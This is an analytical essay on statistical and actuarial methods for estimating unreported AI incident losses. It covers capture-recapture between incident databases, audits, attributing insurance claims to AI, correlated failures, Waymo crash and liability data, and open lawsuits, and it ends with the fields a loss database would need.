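Recorded losses can't show what share of losses gets reported, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Consumer fraud shows how large the correction can be. Americans aged 60 and over reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses for 2024 to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency. According to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*, the agency's estimate of the true total ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method.

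One source of information is the overlap between databases. If database A has 100 incidents, database B has 80, and 40 are in both, then A caught half of B's incidents. If A also caught half of all incidents, there were 200. In general,

estimated incidents = (number in A × number in B) / number in both.

This method, known as capture-recapture, assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. That assumption fails when both databases are more likely to record severe incidents. Suppose there are 1,000 small incidents and 100 large ones, and each database independently records 20% of the small and 80% of the large. Each then has 280 entries, with 104 in common, and the formula gives about 750 incidents instead of 1,100. Applying it separately to small and large incidents gives the correct total for each, along with a reporting probability for each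 size.

Differences in novelty cause the same error, and incidents are harder to sort by novelty than by loss. If half of the small incidents have a 35% chance of entering each database and the other half a 5% chance, the formula gives 640 small incidents when there are actually 1,000. Shared sources lower the estimate further, and Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw largely on the same ones. Because all these errors make the estimate too low, it is best read as a minimum.

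Failing to match records of the same incident can instead raise the estimate. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657 in May 2024, and notes that the two have different data structures. If 400 entries matched, the formula would give about 1,490 incidents. If an analyst found only 200 of those matches, it would give about 2,970. The formula also treats an event that meets only one database's definition of an incident as one that the other database missed.

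Zens and Sigman (2026) give an example of a fuller analysis in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*. They used a single database of 1,562 fatal incidents that lists the sources for each, and they grouped the sources into international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model divides incidents into hidden classes, each with its own typical death toll and its own chance of being reported by each group. They assume that the groups report independently within a class, and they estimate how many incidents no group reported and how many people died in them.

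Zens and Sigman estimate a total of between 2,170 and 2,952 incidents (95% interval). The probability that an incident is reported is slightly above 60% when there are few deaths and about 75% when there are more. If that rise spans a hundredfold difference in deaths, the reporting probability grows as the number of deaths raised to a power of only about 0.05. The same approach could work for the AI Incident Database, whose entries cite news stories, academic articles, legal filings and social media posts. But Zens and Sigman warn that their database may not list every source that reported an incident, and that the key assumptions cannot be tested. AI failures are also much harder to recognise than shipwrecks.

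*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies overlap methods to a related problem, counting the actions of AI agents that are missing from several incomplete logs. In a live test with real data loss, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records. In simulations with exact identifiers, about 95% of the intervals contained the true count. When Theodoro instead matched records by what the action did, the share fell to 89% in one setting and 40% in another. It fell to 19% when the logs lost 20% more of the actions that one of the data sources couldn't see. The intervals barely widened, so nothing in the output revealed the problem. Incident databases have no shared identifiers, and their omissions depend on the incident, so an overlap estimate for them could be just as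 wrong without any warning.

### Mandatory reports and audits

Comparing a public database with a mandatory register needs fewer assumptions. If the register contains every incident of some type, we can estimate the probability that a small incident reaches the public database as the share of the register's small incidents that also appear there. The same method works for large incidents. It requires matching incidents between the two sources and knowing how severe each one was.

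Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals from Californian collision reports and the AI Incident Database. They also used each source separately to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, when chance alone would give about 10%. The AI Incident Database had no incidents in 54% of months, while the Californian reports had at least one in every month. Shifts in the collision reports in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 did not appear in the AI Incident Database. None of these results gives a curve for r(x), and even a complete curve for self-driving cars might not apply to invoicing agents, whose failures don't block traffic or attract bystanders who might record them.

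An audit could cover types of AI system that have no register. Auditors would randomly sample companies that use AI, list every incident they find in the logs and support tickets, and check which ones are in the public database. The main assumptions are that the logs contain the incidents and that the companies that agree to take part are typical. Companies with poor controls might well refuse, or have no usable logs.

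Audits need to be fairly large when reporting is rare. If auditors find 200 small incidents and ten of them are in the database, the estimated reporting probability is 5%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 8%. Each recorded incident could then represent anywhere from 12 to 50 real ones, which is still a far narrower range than the recorded losses alone can give. The auditors would only have to count the small failures, as Hadley and colleagues advise banks to do, without estimating the dollar loss from each one. No audit of this kind seems to have been published for AI incidents.

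## How incident reports differ from insurance claims

An incident database would differ from a claims file even if an analyst knew the reporting probability at every loss size. Actuaries developed their estimators for losses under a contract, which defines what counts as one loss, who bears it and when the amount is final. AI incident reports are not based on such a contract. Insurers' records of AI losses might provide the missing information, but so far they share many of the same problems.

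### One loss per incident, in dollars

The estimators need a dollar amount, or at least a range, for each incident, but many AI harms don't have one. A fake video of a politician, for example, can do damage without costing anyone an identifiable sum. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, RAND, September 2026) examined 713 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and 249 lawsuits. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), 599 of the incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes.

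The usual fix is a two-part model, which estimates the share of incidents that cost money and fits the lognormal only to those losses. Our invented example has 200 incidents a year, with a median loss of $50,000 and a σ of 2. Suppose another 300 incidents each year cost nothing. The median across all 500 is then zero and the mean falls from $369,000 to $148,000, but the annual total stays the same. The model works only if the records distinguish "no financial loss" from "amount unknown".

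The lawsuits mostly concern different events from the incidents. Hinton reports that 150 of the 249 lawsuits (60%) were about intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. An analyst who took the frequency from the incidents and the average loss from the lawsuits would multiply the number of deepfakes by the cost of copyright disputes. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, points out that companies that merely use AI, the clients insurance brokers care about, barely appear in either set.

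When an incident does cost money, several parties may bear the loss. In one scenario from the Lloyd's Market Association (2026), executives base a strategic decision on a faulty AI analysis, the share price drops, and investors sue. The company loses money on the decision, its directors' insurer may pay for the lawsuit, and the fall in market value could exceed both. *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, by the law firm Saxe Doernberger & Vita, lists liability chains with several parties and insurers among the questions courts will probably have to settle.

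Splitting a loss between insurers changes the number and size of the recorded losses but not their total. If each of our 200 incidents leads to two equal claims, there are 400 claims, and the median and the 1% tail quantile both halve, the median to $25,000. A distribution fitted correctly to these claims would understate the largest incidents by half. If the claims share an event number, the analyst can correct this by adding up the claims for each incident before fitting.

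### Whether AI caused the loss

AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers based on claims data alone, according to a November 2026 Allianz Commercial press release, republished by LiveNews.co.nz as *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026). Allianz also warns that insurers may record AI losses as cyber, directors' liability, product liability or crime claims. According to Hinton's account of the full Allianz report, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026), most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI-driven claims.

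In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four AI scenarios: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Each involves different policies, though Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the companies did not say which. Searching a single line of insurance would therefore miss whole types of loss, and adjusting for a threshold can't recover them.

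Allianz sorts AI losses into four types, and they don't all measure the same thing:

- Direct: the AI system itself causes the harm, for example through wrong advice.
- AI-related: AI matters, but the loss comes from governance or legal trouble, such as a lawsuit over exaggerated AI capabilities ("AI washing").
- AI-accelerated: criminals use AI to make fraud or cyberattacks more effective.
- AI-dependency: something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the damage worse.

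One of Allianz's dependency cases was a retailer that used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. When an outage stopped the platform, staff had to use paper, which led to wrong orders and delays. Suppose such an outage costs $3 million but would have cost $1 million with a good backup plan. The AI loss is zero, $2 million or $3 million, depending on the rule for attributing losses. The same question applies to fraud, since some victims would have lost money to an ordinary scam. The choice of rule greatly affects the total. Hinton cites an FBI figure of $893 million for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025, and a database restricted to direct losses would presumably exclude nearly all of it.

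Attribution to AI can also depend on the size of the loss. A company that loses $20 million will probably pay for an investigation that finds AI's role, while one that loses $20,000 probably won't. The claims labelled as AI are then larger on average than all the claims AI contributed to, which is the same bias that arises when the press prefers expensive incidents.

An insurer can correct much of this by reviewing a random sample of the claims it did not label as AI. Suppose it has 10,000 claims, 50 of them labelled, and reviewers find that AI played a material part in 10 of the 500 unlabelled claims they read. The 9,950 unlabelled claims would then include about 199 AI losses, bringing the total to about 249, with a 95% range of roughly 145 to 415. Sampling small and large claims separately would also show whether labelling depends on size. But Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey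 area" in which AI's involvement is "difficult, if not impossible, to prove", so reviewers would need an "unknown" category and the insurer would have to report a wider range.

### Incidents with a shared cause

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the records, which is correct only if the incidents are independent, but many AI systems run on the same few models and cloud services. Hinton quotes Michael Bruch of Allianz Commercial as warning that "an issue with one model could become a worldwide issue". The RAND report lists several ways losses can accumulate, including an attack that works on many systems at once, the failure of a common supplier, and a court ruling that makes a widespread practice unlawful. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* links the insurers' search for AI exclusions to concern about correlated losses.

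In the next table, the average stays at 200 incidents and $74 million a year, but the way the incidents arise changes. Faults occur at random, and "related" means that the log-losses from the same fault have a correlation of 0.5.

| Source of the incidents | Standard deviation of the yearly count | Standard deviation of the yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate faults | 14 | $39 million |
| 20 faults with 10 incidents each, unrelated losses | 45 | $42 million |
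| 20 faults with 10 incidents each, related losses | 45 | $57 million |
| 2 faults with 100 incidents each, related losses | 141 | $146 million |

In the second row, clustering alone hardly changes the yearly total because individual losses already vary so much. The danger comes from large clusters of similar losses. In the last row, about one year in seven would have no incidents, and an insurer could easily mistake such a year for evidence that the risk is small.

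When incidents share a fault, the fitted median and σ of single incidents are much less certain than they look, though they aren't biased in any particular direction. If 100 log-losses come from ten faults with ten incidents each and a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as one from 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent losses. The usual standard error is then too small by a factor of 2.3. If the records identify the fault, an analyst can correct this by resampling whole faults instead of single incidents and refitting each time. Resampling can't produce a worldwide model failure that isn't in the data, so an insurer has to add that possibility as a separate scenario.

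A database may also record all the harm from one fault as a single incident. If a billing agent overcharges 1,000 customers by $2,000 each, the combined loss is $2 million, which exceeds our $1 million cap. If the database instead treated each overcharge as a separate incident, all of them would fall below the $50,000 threshold and be left out of the data.

Insurance claims can also depend on what counts as one occurrence. With a deductible of $10,000 per occurrence, the insurer pays nothing if each overcharge is a separate occurrence, but up to $1,990,000 if the fault behind them is a single occurrence. Saxe Doernberger & Vita list as another open question whether AI harm counts as an "occurrence" at all under general liability policies. A database that records both the total loss and the number of customers lets the analyst use either definition consistently, but the total alone is not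 enough.

### Crash reports and liability claims for the same cars

Driverless cars are unusual in having both incident reports and insurance claims for the same system. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analysed Waymo's crash reports to the US regulator NHTSA. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues), a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used liability claims instead.

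| | Crash reports | Liability claims |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Crashes with the driving system engaged, whoever was at fault | Third-party claims for property damage or injury |
| Miles | About 116 million, June 2025 to April 2026 | 25.3 million, in an earlier period |
| Records | 648 | 11 (nine for property damage, two for injury) |
| Rate per million miles | 5.6 | 0.43 |

There were about 13 times as many crash reports as claims per mile. Both rates are valid, but they measure different things, and Jang warns that an insurer setting prices must use claims. The factor of 13 isn't a reliable conversion rate because the software and the mix of cities changed between the two periods. The claim rate is also based on only 11 claims, so its 95% range from chance alone is 0.22 to 0.78 per million miles.

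Whether a crash leads to an insurance claim depends on fault as well as cost. If it depended only on cost, 92% of crashes would fall below the threshold for a claim, which for σ = 2 would put the threshold at about 17 times the median crash cost. Suppose instead that Waymo was at fault in a third of crashes, regardless of their cost, and that only those can lead to a claim. The same counts then imply a threshold of only about 4.3 times the median. In that case, an analyst who ignored fault would put the threshold four times too high and get the severity distribution wrong.

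*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts even smaller events, including contacts at under 2 mph and a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. It cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of accidents with only property damage are never reported to the police, which excludes contacts that cause no damage. Comparing Waymo's count with police-reported crashes would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is.

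Comparisons are more reliable when both groups' losses are recorded through the same process. Di Lillo and colleagues compared insurance claims for both groups and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. A threshold that affects both groups equally largely cancels out of such a ratio, even if its value is unknown. But the ratio gives only relative frequency, and Waymo's eleven claims are far too few to estimate σ, even with exact amounts for all of them.

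### Changing systems and unknown exposure

Fitting one distribution to several years of losses assumes that later losses resemble earlier ones. Jang points out that each software release changes the insured risk abruptly, whereas human drivers as a group change gradually. The size of losses can change as well as their frequency. According to the Allianz press release, an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one caught early, so better detection would move many losses from the top of the distribution to the bottom.

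When a database combines losses from old and new versions of a system, the mixture can be hard to notice. Suppose half of the losses come from an old version with a median of $150,000 and half from the current one with a median of $50,000. The combined median is about $87,000, which is wrong for the system now in use, but the combined σ rises only from 2 to 2.07, and no goodness-of-fit test would detect the mixture in a small database.

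Actuaries repair this with credibility weighting, which combines a group's own experience with the average for all groups. The group's own result gets a weight of

Z = w/(w + K),

where w is the amount of data and K is larger when groups differ less. Jang's city weights correspond to a K of about 56 million miles. Phoenix, with 46.6 million miles, gets a weight of 0.455, so its own rate of 2.90 crashes per million miles and the overall 5.59 combine to give 4.37. The same idea works for severity. If σ is 2 within each software version and the log-means of versions have a standard deviation of 0.5, K is 4/0.25 = 16 losses. A version with 16 recorded losses would get half the weight, although with a threshold and a cap it would need more.

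In Jang's tests, models that combined information in this way predicted a left-out city much better than a model with one rate for all cities. The forecasts for new cities are harder to trust. Boston's median forecast is 1.18 crashes per million miles, below the range of 2.90 to 10.15 for the four existing cities. The published formula for a new city appears to leave out the effect of the software version. The version behind about 99% of the records is estimated to multiply the rate by about six, so including it would raise Boston's forecast to around seven. That estimate is also doubtful, because Jang's mileage figures are by city and not by version, so a version with few crashes may just have driven few miles.

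Waymo publishes its mileage, but Jang still had to interpolate between milestones, and the plausible range of 100 to 130 million miles gives a rate of 5.0 to 6.5 crashes per million miles. Most AI systems have no public measure of use. The Allianz report cites counts from the MIT AI Risk Initiative of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. If AI use had grown fivefold over those two years, the rate of incidents per use would have halved. The counts also vary between reports. *The Watchtower Imperative* gave lower figures for 2024 and 2025, perhaps because it used an earlier version of the data.

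An insurer knows how many policies it sold but may not know how many cover AI losses. Hinton's account of the RAND report divides insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that explicitly cover them, and a third and largest group whose policies don't mention them. In January 2026, an organisation whose forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies made optional exclusions for generative AI available, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted them. If many insurers adopt the exclusions, AI claims could fall even while AI losses rise.

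Companies that buy AI insurance may not be typical. A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, suggests that heavy users of generative AI, and firms that have already had serious incidents, are more interested in buying it. Their claims would overstate the frequency of incidents at other companies. Reweighting by industry, company size and AI use can correct for differences that the insurer has measured. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more. The Geneva Association singles out the maximum possible loss, the average loss and unequal information, and capped data are worst at showing the first two.

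### Lawsuits that are still open

The amount in an AI claim is often not final. Investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in the first eight months of 2026, up from 16 in all of 2025, and many of these must still be open. An insurer's estimate can also be ambiguous. In its press release, Allianz describes vehicle accidents and shareholder lawsuits that "could easily result in total insurance industry losses in the region of US$100mn". Hinton takes this as about $100 million for each case, but it could also mean all of them together. Either way, it is a forecast, so an analyst shouldn't enter it as an exact loss.

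Ordinary right censoring doesn't correctly handle lawsuits that are still open, because it assumes that the point at which we stop observing a loss is unrelated to its final size, beyond the fact that the loss is at least that large. Large lawsuits probably take longer to settle, so an open lawsuit is more likely to be a large one.

Suppose 1,000 lawsuits have final costs with our usual median of $50,000 and σ of 2. After two years, 90% of those that will cost less than $1 million have closed, but only 40% of the larger ones have.

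| | All 1,000 lawsuits | The 866 closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $50,000 | $45,500 |
| Mean | $369,000 | $236,000 |
| 1% tail quantile | $5.2 million | $2.8 million |

Using only closed lawsuits barely changes the median but lowers the mean by about a third and the tail quantile by nearly half. Including open lawsuits as losses of at least the amount paid so far may not help, because those with nothing paid yet have no effect on the fit, like any other incident of unknown cost.

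The correct likelihood needs q(x), the probability that a lawsuit with a final cost of x has closed by now:

- closed lawsuit with cost x: f(x) · q(x)
- open lawsuit: ∫ f(x) · [1 − q(x)] dx, taken over all costs above the amount already paid.

If q is the same at every size, it cancels out and the ordinary formulas apply. If q varies with size, the analyst can also weight each closed lawsuit by 1/q(x). In the example, a closed lawsuit above $1 million counts 2.5 times and a smaller one counts 1.11 times, which restores the true proportions.

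Actuaries estimate q from older claims that have nearly all closed, because the final costs of open lawsuits are unknown. This is difficult for AI, which has few such older claims. Closing times from other copyright or securities lawsuits are a reasonable substitute, but the analyst should try several versions of q and show how much the tail changes. Factors from ordinary car insurance may not transfer even to driverless cars, since Jang expects claims to emerge faster when vehicles carry so many sensors.

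A court ruling can also create a loss long after the event. If a judge decides in 2029 that a common way of using AI in 2026 was unlawful, incidents that had cost nothing could all become expensive at the same time. Estimates of q from past lawsuits don't account for this.

### What an AI loss database would need to record

Allianz is building a framework to classify AI claims by cause of loss across all lines of insurance. CyberCube, a risk-modelling firm, similarly links types of AI event to types of policy and lets each insurer fill in its own details. Cause codes would help to find losses that insurers now file under other categories, but the estimators also require other data. The following fields would deal with most of the problems above.

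| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| One event number across reports, claims and insurers | Adding up split losses and removing duplicates |
| Amount, currency and date, marked as exact, a range or a minimum | Using the right term in the likelihood |
| Who bore the loss and which costs it includes | Keeping a vendor's payment separate from its customer's loss |
| The source's threshold and cap | Correcting for truncation and censoring |
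| AI's role, with "unknown" as an option | Fitting direct losses separately from fraud and outages |
| Underlying fault, model and version | Allowing for shared causes and changing systems |
| Number of people or firms affected | Treating composite entries consistently |
| Filing date, closing date and amount paid so far | Estimating how closure depends on size |
| Amount of use in the period, such as customers or miles | Turning counts into rates |
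| Number of incidents below the threshold | Turning truncation into censoring |

The last two describe each company or insurer, not each incident, so they would take one line per reporting period. The currency also needs a field. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million to a deepfake video call in 2024, probably the same scam that other sources report as a $25.6 million loss. Someone merging those records without currencies could count them as two losses.

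Insurers already have much of this information for the claims they pay, but companies won't readily publish confidential settlements. A shared pool like ORX, which financial firms use, could collect the exact amounts and release only fitted parameters or the number of losses in each size band. Each band should span at most a factor of ten, and the pool should report how many distinct faults caused the losses in it.
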